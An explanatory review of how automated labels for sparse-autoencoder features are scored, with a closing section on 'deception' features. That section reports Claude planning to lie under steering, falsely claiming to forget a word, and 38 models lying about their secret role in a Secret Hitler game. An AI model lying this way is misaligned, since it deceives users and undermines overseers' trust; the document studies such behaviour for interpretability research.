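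The two tests can disagree. One Gemma feature was active on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because Magento". Its label described verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. The label scored 90 percent on fuzzing but only 43 percent on detection. The scorer could recognize a marked "is" as a linking verb, but the label was little help in picking out the passages where the feature was active. High fuzzing and low detection scores together suggest that a label identifies the right words but is wrong about when the feature responds to them.

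Fuzzing agreed best with people's judgments. Raters scored how well labels fitted particular passages on a four-point scale, covering 81 labels and 700 passages. The rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for the simulation score and 0.59 for detection. This is good evidence that fuzzing catches labels unrelated to the text. As with the ratings of GPT-4's neuron labels, it's weaker evidence about labels that are too broad.

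In 2024, EleutherAI's researchers inspected individual features and found that the fuzzing scorer "utterly fails" on wrongly marked passages, even though the marks were on random tokens. They suspected that the task was too hard for the model.

The main attraction of both tests is their price. Paulo and colleagues estimated what it would cost to score 100,000 features on 100 passages each:

| Test | With Llama 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
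|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens in one call | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation needs the scorer's probabilities for the tokens in the prompt. The companies behind the best closed models did not provide these, so only the expensive form was available for those models. Delphi also includes an even cheaper test, which uses a small embedding model to turn the label and the passages into vectors and checks whether the label is closer to the activating passages than to the others. This test would cost about $50 for the same 100,000 features, but its rank correlation with human ratings was only 0.32.

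### Intervention scoring

Detection and fuzzing ask when a feature is active. Intervention scoring concerns what it does to the model's writing. The researchers let the subject model continue a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature steered. The scorer then reads each continuation, and the researchers measure how probable it finds the label afterwards:

S = average of [log p(label | steered text) − log p(label | normal text)]

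If the scorer gives "anxiety" a probability of 1 in 1,000 after the normal text and 1 in 100 after the steered text, that pair contributes log 10, or about 2.3. Very strong steering can make almost any feature look easy to interpret, because the model produces the same few tokens whatever the prompt. The researchers therefore compare features at a fixed strength, measured by how much the steering changes the model's next-token probabilities.

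In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. One such feature made the model write words about reputation, although the passages that activated it had no simple pattern. Its input-based label scored 60 percent on detection. Arad and colleagues call features like this output features.

Intervention scoring is the Delphi test that bears most directly on whether an "anxiety" feature makes a model write anxiously. By itself, it doesn't distinguish a feature for anxiety from a feature for anxious vocabulary. If steering fills the text with "worried", the scorer will rate both "anxiety" and "the word 'worried'" as more probable than before, so a researcher would have to score both labels and compare the results.

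### How "anxiety" can score 99 percent or 50 percent

The explainer might label the invented feature that is active only on "worried" as "anxiety". The detection test would then begin with 100 passages that contain "worried". The scorer would accept 99 of them and reject the one about the dog and the sheep.

The other 100 passages come at random from a large body of text. Assume, as before, that one passage in 200 conveys anxiety without the word "worried". The scorer wrongly accepts those and rejects the rest, so on average it is right about 99.5 percent of them:

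½ (0.99 + 0.995) ≈ 0.99

Now replace the random passages with 100 close negatives, all of which convey anxiety without using "worried", such as the one about the man who checks his lock a fifth time. The scorer accepts every one, and the feature is inactive on every one:

½ (0.99 + 0) ≈ 0.50

The feature and the label are the same in both tests. Only the negatives have changed, and the label has gone from nearly perfect to no better than guessing. A third choice, calm passages about exams, would look like a demanding test but would leave the score near 99 percent, because the label "anxiety" doesn't cover them:

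| Label | Random passages | Anxious passages without "worried" | Calm passages about exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the word 'worried'" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "anxiety" | 99% | 50% | 99% |

With random passages, the two labels' scores are one point apart, and a few odd answers from the scorer could reverse their order. A researcher then has almost no reason to prefer either label and will keep whichever one the explainer happened to write.

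A label that is too narrow scores lower whichever negatives are used. Suppose a different feature responds to anxiety in any wording, and "worried" appears in 20 of its 100 activating passages. The label "the word 'worried'" would then score ½ (0.20 + 1) = 0.60. Activating passages can show that a label is too narrow, provided they come from the whole range of activations, but only negatives can show that it is too broad. Psychological labels usually cover many words, so weak negatives raise their scores more often than they raise the score of a label that names one word.

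Weak negatives can also let an overly broad lexical label pass. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but random passages seldom contain "stop", so they will seldom expose the error. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active in less than 0.1 percent of the data, so random negatives can't show whether a feature responds to a token everywhere or only in a certain context. If the "worried" feature were active only when a person feels worried, and not for the sheepdog, the label "the word 'worried'" would pass a test with random passages just as easily.

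Fuzzing wouldn't distinguish the label "anxiety" from "the word 'worried'" either. Its incorrect examples have marks on random tokens, and a scorer would reject a marked "the" under both labels. In 2024, EleutherAI proposed a better version as future work, in which researchers replace the active token with a synonym that doesn't activate the feature. Given "She was nervous about the exam" with "nervous" marked, a scorer would accept the example under "anxiety" and reject it under "the word 'worried'".

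The group also ran a test that is nearly as direct. It picked features whose strongest activations fell on no more than 20 different tokens, and placed each of those tokens among 19 others drawn at random from the vocabulary. If a feature still activates on "worried" among random tokens, it doesn't need a context in which someone is anxious. A feature that stops activating is harder to interpret, because it might need a context involving anxiety or might only need a grammatical sentence. In a sample of 1,000 features from GPT-2, a substantial share of those in early layers passed this test of independence from context. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, have since built on the same idea by inserting tokens into ordinary text and paraphrasing passages.

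### Finding close negatives automatically

Writing good negatives by hand for millions of features is impossible, so researchers have looked for ways to find them. Ma and colleagues, whose 2025 paper found that newer explainers' labels were still too broad, look for sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. They found that these sentences falsify labels more effectively than the usual negatives, and they conclude that existing methods are biased in ways that the usual evaluation hides.

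They changed the explainer as well as the test. It writes each label in separate components, so a feature with several unrelated triggers doesn't need one vague phrase for all of them. It also revises labels step by step, exploring alternatives in a tree. Both changes improved the labels.

Delphi now offers similar negatives. According to the library's documentation, an embedding model turns activating and non-activating passages into vectors, and the search tool FAISS finds the non-activating passages closest in meaning to the activating ones. Delphi can use these passages for scoring and also show some of them to the explainer while it writes the label. An inactive passage such as "She was nervous about her test" would be evidence against the label "anxiety". Users have to select the option to use these negatives.

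Similarity search may match "She was worried about the exam" with other sentences because they mention exams, and a calm sentence about an exam doesn't test the psychological label. If half of the close negatives convey anxiety and the other half are calm, the label "anxiety" scores ½ (0.99 + 0.50) ≈ 0.75. A typical label scores about the same in Paulo and colleagues' standard detection test, so the score alone wouldn't make a researcher suspect a problem. The researcher would have to read the passages that the scorer got wrong and notice that all of them convey anxiety.

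Another way to get negatives is to use passages that activate a feature's neighbors, the SAE features with similar directions, which often divide up a single subject. The neighbors of a "worried" feature might respond to "nervous" or "afraid", which would make their passages ideal negatives. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant share of labels could not distinguish a feature from its close neighbors. EleutherAI tried using neighbors' passages as negatives in 2024 but put the results in an appendix, because the method didn't fully account for neighboring features sometimes being active on the same text.

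### What an audit of 50 labels found

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked how Delphi's labels fail in practice, in a project for the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentoring program for AI safety research. They took the first 50 features of an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and compared each Delphi label with one written by a person. They wanted labels to cover most of a feature's activations, stay short, survive attempts to break them, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50 labels, or 38 percent, failed:

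| Problem | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Described inputs when the feature is mainly about the next token | 7 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

Their list of problems has no category for psychological overstatement. A label with this problem could fall under "too broad", but the mistakes they describe are of a different kind. Delphi attributed one feature to the preposition "on", but the feature responds to nouns related to television. It described another as detecting short substrings, when the real pattern is tokens that end in "u". A third label used 89 words to list days of the week and times, where "temporal information in formal event announcements" would have been enough. In the first and third cases, Delphi focused on individual words and missed the more general description.

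Next, the two researchers scored three sets of labels on 27 features. One set came from Delphi. Another came from an agent they had built, which could write test sentences, steer the model and revise its label. Interpretability experts wrote the third set using Neuronpedia, where they could try prompts and steer the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the automated labels and did all the scoring.

| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing |
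|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% |

Delphi labeled one feature "The phrase 'so far'", a plain lexical label that scored 97.5 percent on detection. The expert's label for the same feature was more exact but scored 59 percent. The expert had found that the feature was also active in "thus far" and "to date", and had specified which word of each phrase activates it.

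Delphi's explainer named the phrase "so far" in its label, and the label scored well. An explainer prone to psychological language could have written about expectation or patience instead. Other Delphi-style labels look similarly literal. *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* (2026) describes a test on 40 features of Gemma 3 27B, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled each feature from the five passages that activated it most strongly. The labels tended to name concrete tokens, such as "Cyrillic verb suffixes" and "currency symbols". Paulo and colleagues print eight labels for features that were active in a sentence quoting someone who is delighted with an "awesome opportunity". Most are about pronouns, verbs or nouns, and none names enthusiasm or any other emotion. The closest to a psychological label describes adjectives for a person's expertise.

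Together, these samples are fairly good evidence against a general bias toward psychological labels, because some of them should show it if explainers used such labels whenever they could. But most of the features gave explainers little reason to use one. It would be more informative to measure how often explainers choose a psychological label when the active tokens are emotion words and a list of those words would fit equally well. None of these studies measured this, and 50 labels from one layer could miss a strong bias in that small group of features.

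The experts' longer "so far" label probably scored 38 points lower because the scorer had trouble applying a complicated description, which is roughly how Parkhamchuk and Payne explain it. The label's content is an unlikely cause, since a passage that contains "so far" fits both labels, and few random passages contain "thus far" or "to date". They found that the strongest passages tend to look clean, while weaker activations, which make up more than 98 percent of the total, are much noisier. A label that covers the noise needs qualifications, which make it harder for the scorer to apply. Parkhamchuk and Payne also judged the experts' labels by their own criteria, so "more exact" is partly their opinion.

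If that explanation is right, the tests favor short labels over careful ones, which could help "anxiety" in some cases. Suppose a feature is active on "worried", "uneasy" and "on edge" but not on "afraid" or "nervous". The correct label is an awkward list with exceptions. "Anxiety" is a single word that any scorer can apply, and with random negatives its score doesn't drop for being wrong about "afraid". If a feature is active only on "worried", the lexical label is also short, so it isn't at a disadvantage.

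Features with one dominant token also generally scored better. Parkhamchuk and Payne sorted the 27 features by the share of activation that falls on the most common token. Where that share was at least half, the best of the three labels averaged 91.6 percent. Where it was below a tenth, the best averaged 76.7 percent. Each of these groups had only five features, but the pattern makes sense, because a feature that responded to anxiety would be active on many different words and scenes. Its correct label might well score lower than the correct label of a feature for "worried". A researcher who keeps only the highest-scoring features could therefore discard the ones that respond to anxiety itself.

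The agent optimized for these scores, and this affected which experiments it ran. It could test a label against sentences that should not activate the feature, and in one case this worked very well. Sentences about music videos did not activate a feature, which showed that it was about recorded evidence and not the word "video". But the agent often neglected such experiments. On one feature it tried 45 rewordings of a label in a row for a gain of 2 percent. It rarely used steering, since discoveries about a feature's effect on output don't raise detection or fuzzing scores. A simple script that tried several styles of label and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent.

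*Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* describes a system that proposes competing labels, tests them with targeted prompts and evaluates them with several measures. On Gemma-2 models, its labels were better than those an explainer writes in one attempt. Competing labels would help with the "worried" feature, because a system that has both "anxiety" and "the word 'worried'" as candidates can look for a passage that fits one label but not the other.

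### Would the same label get the same score again?

A score is only useful for choosing labels or features if it stays roughly the same when someone repeats the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues measured how stable the scores are. They used SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the pipeline at a time: the body of text, the random draw of activating passages, the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini) or the wording of the label. Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout.

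They summarize the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance between features reflects lasting differences in their scores. The variance within features reflects how much a single feature's score changes when the researchers repeat the test under changed conditions. Suppose the lasting differences between features have a standard deviation of 10 points. If repeated scores for a single feature also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the ICC is 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5. If they have a standard deviation of 20 points, the ICC falls to 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good. Estimates can be slightly negative when repeated scores for the same feature differ at least as much as scores for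 different features.

The table gives the ICC for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B. Purity, a test from other work, measures whether a feature's highest activations occur only for the concept in the label.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
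| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Every test was unreliable even when the different passages were drawn from the same text. This is not visible in the averages, since the mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four bodies of text while the scores of individual features rose and fell. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, or less. A researcher who picks the highest-scoring "anxiety" feature in a model may well get a different one on another draw.

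Some of the variation between bodies of text may be real, because a feature can respond to one thing in computer code and another in encyclopedia articles. But scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, two similar general collections, and van der Ben and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise.

Detection was the steadiest test overall, and rewording labels barely changed how it ranked features. This complicates the explanation of the experts' poor results, although a paraphrase usually leaves a label about as simple as it was, while the experts added conditions. Fuzzing was unreliable everywhere, including when only the wording changed. A feature's fuzzing score could therefore depend on whether its label is "anxiety" or "feelings of worry". Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing agreed best with people, but they compared different labels at one time rather than several wordings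 of the same label, so both findings can be true.

Even a precise test will have a low ICC if all the features in a sample are about equally easy to describe, because the variance between them is then small. Van der Ben and colleagues also compared scores across features, whereas someone choosing between "anxiety" and "the word 'worried'" for one feature can score both labels on the same passages, so that neither label gets easier passages by chance. That comparison should be considerably more reliable than the table suggests, but the study didn't test it.

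Van der Ben and colleagues say that their study measures consistency, not truth. They recommend that researchers repeat the scoring on several draws before relying on it, and look for an ICC of at least 0.5 and an overlap between the top features of at least twice the chance level. These checks can't detect an error that recurs on every draw. Their detection test also used random negatives, so the label "anxiety" would score about 99 percent for the "worried" feature each time.

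## The same features described in free prose and in a restricted language

Researchers can check whether an explainer adds unnecessary psychology to its labels by having it describe the same features in both ordinary English and a language with little room for commentary. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Semantic Regexes*. A semantic regex is a short formal description modeled on regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. Huang and colleagues had suggested a restricted language after finding English too vague for describing neurons.

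### Symbols, lexemes, fields and contexts

Boggust and colleagues designed the language by looking through thousands of features on Neuronpedia and adding a component when they found a recurring pattern that the language could not yet express. The table applies the four main components to the invented "worried" feature.

| Component | What it matches | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | an exact string | `[:symbol worried:]` | includes "The dog worried the sheep" |
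| Lexeme | a word in all its grammatical forms | `[:lexeme worry:]` | adds "Stop worrying" |
| Field | words or phrases with related meanings | `[:field anxiety:]` | adds "She was nervous about the exam" |
| Context | another component, but only in a certain setting | `@{:context human feelings:}([:symbol worried:])` | excludes "The dog worried the sheep" |

The explainer can also combine components. Two in a row match a sequence, so `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` matches "8 p.m." A vertical bar means "or", and a question mark makes a component optional. For example, `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches both "a red rose" and "a daisy".

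An explainer can still write a psychological label in this language, but only as a field or a context, so the label has to specify either the word or the concept. An English label such as "words related to anxiety" can be read either way.

A field's boundaries are still vague. In an example from Boggust and colleagues, the explainer wrote `[:field musician:]` for a feature that activates on the names of famous musicians such as Taylor Swift. This description wrongly implies that "guitarist" would strongly activate the feature. Similarly, `[:field anxiety:]` doesn't specify whether the field includes a man checking his lock for the fifth time. The language also has no component for specifying who is anxious.

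### How the labels compared

Boggust and colleagues took 100 features per layer from SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o-mini wrote and scored all the labels. For the English labels, they used one prompt in OpenAI's style, which includes a feature's top five passages, and one in EleutherAI's style, which includes the top 20. The prompt for semantic regexes includes the top ten.

In the table, the first score is for GPT-2 and the second is for the smaller of two Gemma SAEs. The lengths cover all the SAEs, and the repetition test used only GPT-2.

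| | English, OpenAI style | English, EleutherAI style | Semantic regex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.45 / 0.34 | 0.70 / 0.59 | 0.68 / 0.57 |
| Detection | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.81 / 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.83 / 0.77 |
| Purity | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.66 / 0.58 |
| Median length in characters | 55 | 139 | 41 |
| Identical labels on repeated runs | 12.2% | 0% | 33.6% |

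Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as English labels. This holds for clarity, but the EleutherAI-style labels scored 5 to 19 points higher on the other three tests. Some of that gap may come from the scorer, GPT-4o-mini, which had only a brief description of the new language and a few examples. The researchers saw it misread some components.

Clarity is the most useful of these tests for psychological labels. Detection and fuzzing used random negatives here, so they could hardly distinguish "anxiety" from "the word 'worried'". To measure clarity, the researchers have a model write new texts from the label and check whether these activate the feature more strongly than random texts do:

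clarity = 2 × AUC − 1

AUC is the probability that a generated text activates the feature more strongly than a random one, with ties counted as half. Suppose random text never activates the "worried" feature. If the label were "the word 'worried'", the model would use the word in every text, and the label would score 1. If the label were "anxiety", the model might use the word in 30 texts out of 100. The AUC would be 0.30 + ½ × 0.70 = 0.65, and the clarity would be 0.30.

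A method that often names states of mind instead of words should therefore score low on clarity. The OpenAI-style labels did score low, but labels that are wrong or too broad in some other way would also score low. The small explainer also contributed to the low scores. When the researchers used GPT-4o as both explainer and scorer on 520 GPT-2 features, the clarity of the OpenAI-style labels rose from 0.45 to 0.59, while the scores of the other two methods hardly changed.

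The EleutherAI-style labels scored as well as the regexes on clarity, but they could still contain psychological additions. At 139 characters, a label has room for both the trigger and a comment about it. A model that writes texts from such a label will usually include the trigger, so the comment lowers the clarity score very little. For a feature active on the number 54, the regex was `[:symbol 54:]`. The English label also included the number but added that it indicates "a year, time, or numeric reference frequently associated with events".

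For the repetition test, the explainer labeled each feature five times, each time from a different random sample of the passages that activate it. Only exact matches counted, which favors short labels in a fixed notation. Two English labels with the same meaning but different wording counted as different, so the 0 percent figure does not mean that the labels' meaning kept changing.

Small differences in wording can mislead. Two Gemma features in different layers were both active on the token "Advertisement". The explainer labeled one "the word Advertisement" and the other "advertisement markers", but it gave both the same regex. A reader of the English labels might conclude that the model recognizes a word in one layer and its function in another. If the labels were "the word 'worried'" and "anxiety", the same accidental difference in wording would look like evidence that the model moves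 from a word to a feeling.

### The feature for "expected to"

Boggust and colleagues also tested how well people understand the labels. They recruited 24 AI practitioners and chose 12 GPT-2 features whose English and regex labels both scored above 75 percent on detection, and they checked by hand that these labels were accurate. Each participant saw three features with English labels in the EleutherAI style and three others with regexes. For each feature, they wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss.

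Participants did as well or better with regexes on 9 of the 12 features. Only about six people saw each label, so the result for any single feature depends on very few answers.

One feature was active on variants of "expected to". Its English label included the remark that the phrase is "frequently used to indicate anticipation or prediction". One participant took this as part of the condition for activation, so they wrote a near miss about a man who does not know the meaning of the phrase "expected to". Nobody in that sentence anticipates anything, but the feature was highly active on it. Participants who saw the regex, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, wrote phrases that strongly activated the feature and near misses that did not.

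The English label was true of the phrase, since people do use "expected to" for predictions. The mistake was to treat this fact about English as part of what activates the feature. The participant accidentally wrote a good test, because the sentence keeps the phrase without the anticipation, much as "The dog worried the sheep" keeps the word "worried" without the anxiety. Though only one sentence, it is direct evidence that the feature can activate without anticipation. Testing whether anticipation alone activates the feature would require sentences that make predictions in other words.

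The English label for a feature that is active on times followed by "p.m." also misled one participant. The label mentioned hours in the "p.m." format, but the participant took this to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m." Everyone who saw the regex included "p.m."

English was substantially better for two features. One was active on days of the week in full sentences. Many participants who saw `[:field days of the week:]` wrote a single word, such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The English label, "days of the week indicating specific events", prompted longer phrases with higher activations.

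The words "indicating specific events" helped here, even though they look like the same sort of comment as "anticipation or prediction", so deleting everything in a label except the trigger would be a mistake. If a feature were active on "worried" only when a person feels worried, `[:symbol worried:]` would leave out the psychological part that matters. The explainer could add a context, but it would first have to detect that the feature depends on context.

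### Where the extra meaning could come from

The explainer's instructions are one possible source. OpenAI's prompt discourages lists of words, and two of its three sample answers describe ordinary words by theme. In one, the active token is "arrest", from "cardiac arrest", and the answer is "words related to physical medical conditions". In the other, the active tokens include "together", "we" and "all", and the answer is "phrases related to community". An explainer that follows these examples could easily turn "worried" into "anxiety".

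The prompt for semantic regexes tells the explainer to work in the opposite order, looking first for an exact phrase, then for grammatical variants, and only then for related meanings. The explainer should add a context only if all the passages share it. These instructions may do as much as the restricted language to make the regexes literal. Boggust and colleagues did not give the same instructions to an explainer writing in English, so their comparison can't separate the two causes.

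Some prompts rule out lexical labels. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained on activations averaged over longer stretches of text. They instructed their explainer to describe a "topic, domain, style, intent, or discourse function" and not to search for a trigger token. Under these instructions, the explainer must give a broader label even to a feature that responds only to "worried".

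The same study suggests that such labels would often be wrong for an ordinary SAE. For each of 1,000 randomly chosen features from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a judge model read ten passages that strongly activated the feature. A feature passed if at least six of its passages shared a concept and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, was enough to explain the pattern. Only 17.2 percent of the ordinary SAE's features passed, compared with 34.8 percent for the best of the new SAEs. A feature could also fail because the judge found no consistent pattern, so the failures were not all lexical. But if an explainer names an "intent" for every feature because its prompt asks for one, the word is poor evidence that the feature represents an intent.

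Explainers also see very few passages. *SAGE* (2025), which describes an agent that tests and revises its own labels, argues that labels written in a single pass are often not validated empirically. But more passages alone might not have helped with "expected to". Almost all ordinary uses of the phrase express an expectation, so another hundred would have fitted the longer label just as well. In the comparison above, the explainer that saw 20 passages also wrote much longer labels than the one that saw ten.

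Another possibility is that language models tend to elaborate when they write prose. Two other papers give examples of Neuronpedia labels that go beyond the words that activate the feature. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) compares these labels with ones that a model writes directly from a feature's direction, and *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains an explainer to write labels that predict activations better. The first two rows of the table come from Boggust and colleagues, the next two from *SAEVerbalizer* and the last from *SAEExplainer*.

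| What activates the feature | English label, in full or in part | What the label adds |
|---|---|---|
| variants of "expected to" | "anticipation or prediction" | a mental activity |
| "54" | "frequently associated with events" | a typical use |
| "forever" | "lasting, enduring, eternal states" | a broader concept |
| "lively" | "energetic social activities and atmospheres" | a social setting |
| "Hates" in film titles | "third-person singular verbs" | a grammatical category |

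These cases are the papers' chosen illustrations, so they can't show how common such additions are. But only one of the five labels adds something clearly psychological. The explainer wrote a grammatical label for "hates", even though it is an emotion word and "hatred" would have been an easy label to write. The grammatical label was wrong, since texts written from it failed to activate the feature. These cases look more like a general tendency to overgeneralize than a bias toward psychology.

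Some abstract labels may also be correct, especially in later layers. Boggust and colleagues wrote regexes for 1,000 features per layer and found that those for later layers needed more components and used fewer lexemes and more fields. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found a similar trend when GPT-4 sorted the features of GPT-2 XL into categories. Lexical features made up 55 percent of the first layer but 11 percent of layer 24, where the share of semantic features peaked at 41 percent.

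A constant preference for abstract words can't explain these trends, because it would affect every layer equally. It could still exaggerate them if features in later layers are active on more varied passages. An explainer that finds no word that the passages share may use a vague category, which would make the feature look more abstract than it is.

Guo and colleagues had two graduate students check a sample of GPT-4's decisions. The students moved 11 percent of the features GPT-4 had called semantic into other categories. This fairly low figure is the closest thing to an error rate for mistaking a word or a grammatical pattern for a meaning. But "semantic" is a much broader category than "psychological", and the study tested how GPT-4 sorts features, not how it words their labels. The students could also have made the same mistake as GPT-4 wherever a word and its meaning occur together.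 For example, one feature in the group for social and mental content was active on "believed" in "she believed that he". That passage would fit "verbs that introduce a clause" equally well.

The study also has some independent evidence that the emotion features carry emotional information. The researchers used the features to predict brain activity in eight people during stories. Emotion features did best in two of the regions the researchers had expected from earlier neuroscience, the anterior temporal cortex and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, but a list of emotion words might do the same. All the semantic features together predicted brain activity better than standard ratings of words for qualities such as pleasantness (a correlation of 0.285, compared with 0.194), but there were thousands of features and only four ratings.

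### Do language models see intentions that are not there?

If language models generally read intentions into neutral events, their feature labels might show the same tendency. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested for a similar tendency in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* by giving nine models and about 90 people two ambiguous scenarios. In one, your boss and a coworker suddenly exchange many more emails than usual, and the next day you learn that you are not getting a promotion. Participants rated how likely the events were to be connected on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain".

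The average rating was 4.34 for people and 5.37 for the models. When the researchers changed the scenarios so that the order of events counted against a connection, the ratings of the four models they retested fell to about 2.6.

The researchers also read explanations from three of the models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B inferred hostile intent from neutral behavior in about a fifth of its responses, for example by suggesting that the coworker was trying to undermine the promotion. This looks like the psychological bias in question, but the model's average rating was only 4.14, below the human average. The researchers report no similar analysis of people's explanations, so the study doesn't show that the model infers hostile intent more often than people do. The scenario also suggests hostile intent, because it includes the question of whether the coworker was involved.

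Labeling differs from the promotion scenario, where there may be no connection to find. The passages behind the "worried" feature share both a word and a feeling, so an explainer that writes "anxiety" has picked the wrong one of two real patterns. A tendency to see patterns that don't exist would matter more for features whose passages have nothing in common.

In the study, a reminder to consider alternative explanations and acknowledge uncertainty lowered the ratings by 17 to 26 percent in three models. EleutherAI's labeling prompt, by contrast, forbids lists of possible explanations. Researchers could test a similar remedy on labels by requiring the explainer to propose a lexical alternative to every psychological label, which might lead it to choose the psychological one less often.

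### Nobody seems to have counted the psychological words

No published study appears to have counted how often explainers use psychological words for features whose triggers are known. The closest is a keyword analysis by Zhang and Wang (2026) in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, which sorted labels into groups for XML, punctuation, sentence structure, grammar and function words, but had no group for mental states. The labels they print, for features that account for a large share of total activation, are about things like commas, conjunctions and XML tags. These few examples hint that psychological labels are uncommon among those features, but they don't establish how often such labels occur.

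Adding a group of psychological keywords would be easy, although words like "tense" and "mood" are also grammatical terms. Deciding what to compare the count with is harder. If 2 percent of labels mention an emotion, that could be too many or too few, depending on how many features respond to emotions.

A better study would start with features that respond to particular words regardless of context. Suppose explainers gave psychological labels to 40 percent of the features triggered by emotion words, and equally broad thematic labels to 40 percent of those triggered by words like "forever". That would suggest a general tendency to overgeneralize. If the second figure were only 10 percent, it would be evidence of a specific bias toward psychological labels.

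Boggust and colleagues have put their results online, so such a study could start from them. A researcher could select the features whose regexes contain only symbols and lexemes, and count how often their English labels mention a mental state. "Expected to" would be one case. Because the same explainer also wrote the regexes, the researcher would have to insert the words into unrelated text and check that they still activate the features.

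## "Deception" features in models that lie

A lie often looks the same as an honest statement, so a feature that was active whenever a model lied would be very useful. SAEs contain features labeled "deception", and researchers can test them by putting a model in a situation where it says something that its prompt shows to be false.

### Secrecy and inner conflict in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known early examples come from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024), which describes features of Claude 3 Sonnet for secrecy, manipulation, "treacherous turns", and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. The researchers found features mainly by giving the model a prompt on some subject and checking which features were most active. They used labels written by a language model as a quick guide and compared them to variable names. A variable's name indicates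 what the variable is supposed to hold, but changing the name doesn't change how the program runs.

The passages that most strongly activated these features were mostly about people and companies. For "treacherous turns", they included one about a platform that fills up with ads once it dominates its market and one about a prosecutor who breaks a promise after getting a confession. A psychological label can mean four things, and such passages support only the meanings that are about the text.

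When the researchers steered Claude by raising the secrecy feature to five times its highest observed activation, it planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user and keep a secret.

In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word. A transformer can't do that, but Claude claimed it had. A feature they called "internal conflicts and dilemmas" was active just before the answer. When they raised it to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget things. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

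The top passages for the conflict feature contain words like "quandary", "torn" and "conflicted", so a list of such words would describe those passages well. But a request to forget something is unlikely to contain any of these words, which suggests that the feature responds to more than vocabulary. The experiment doesn't settle whether Claude was in conflict about lying. It used a single prompt, and steering with two quite different features had the same effect, so other disturbances might also have led to an honest answer.

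Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to infer much from the existence of these features. They distinguished between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. They expected a model trained on many stories of betrayal to have features for betrayal, and were more interested in when those features are active. They also noted that a model might use its emotion features while telling someone that it has no emotions. Similarly, a deception feature could be active while a model truthfully explains what a lie is.

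### A game in which lying pays

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) checked whether deception features are active when a model lies. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players have secret loyalties. Three players are Liberals and two are Fascists, one of whom is the Fascist Leader. The Fascists win if the group elects the Leader as president, and the Liberals win by preventing this for ten rounds.

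The model plays the Leader, starting in round six. The prompt contains a prewritten transcript of the first five rounds, which leads up to a confrontation in the sixth. Three players have nominated the model for president. Two players demand to know which side it is on, and one of them adds that silence will count as an admission. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them and the new president can pardon offenders. The model must now give a speech, in which it can admit its role and probably lose, or claim to be a Liberal and perhaps win.

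DeLeeuw and colleagues counted a false claim about the model's side as deception. This definition misses subtler ways to mislead, but it makes the result easy to judge. All 38 models they tested lied at least once, including models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. All six models tested on a version that replaced the political parties with snails and slugs also lied at least once.

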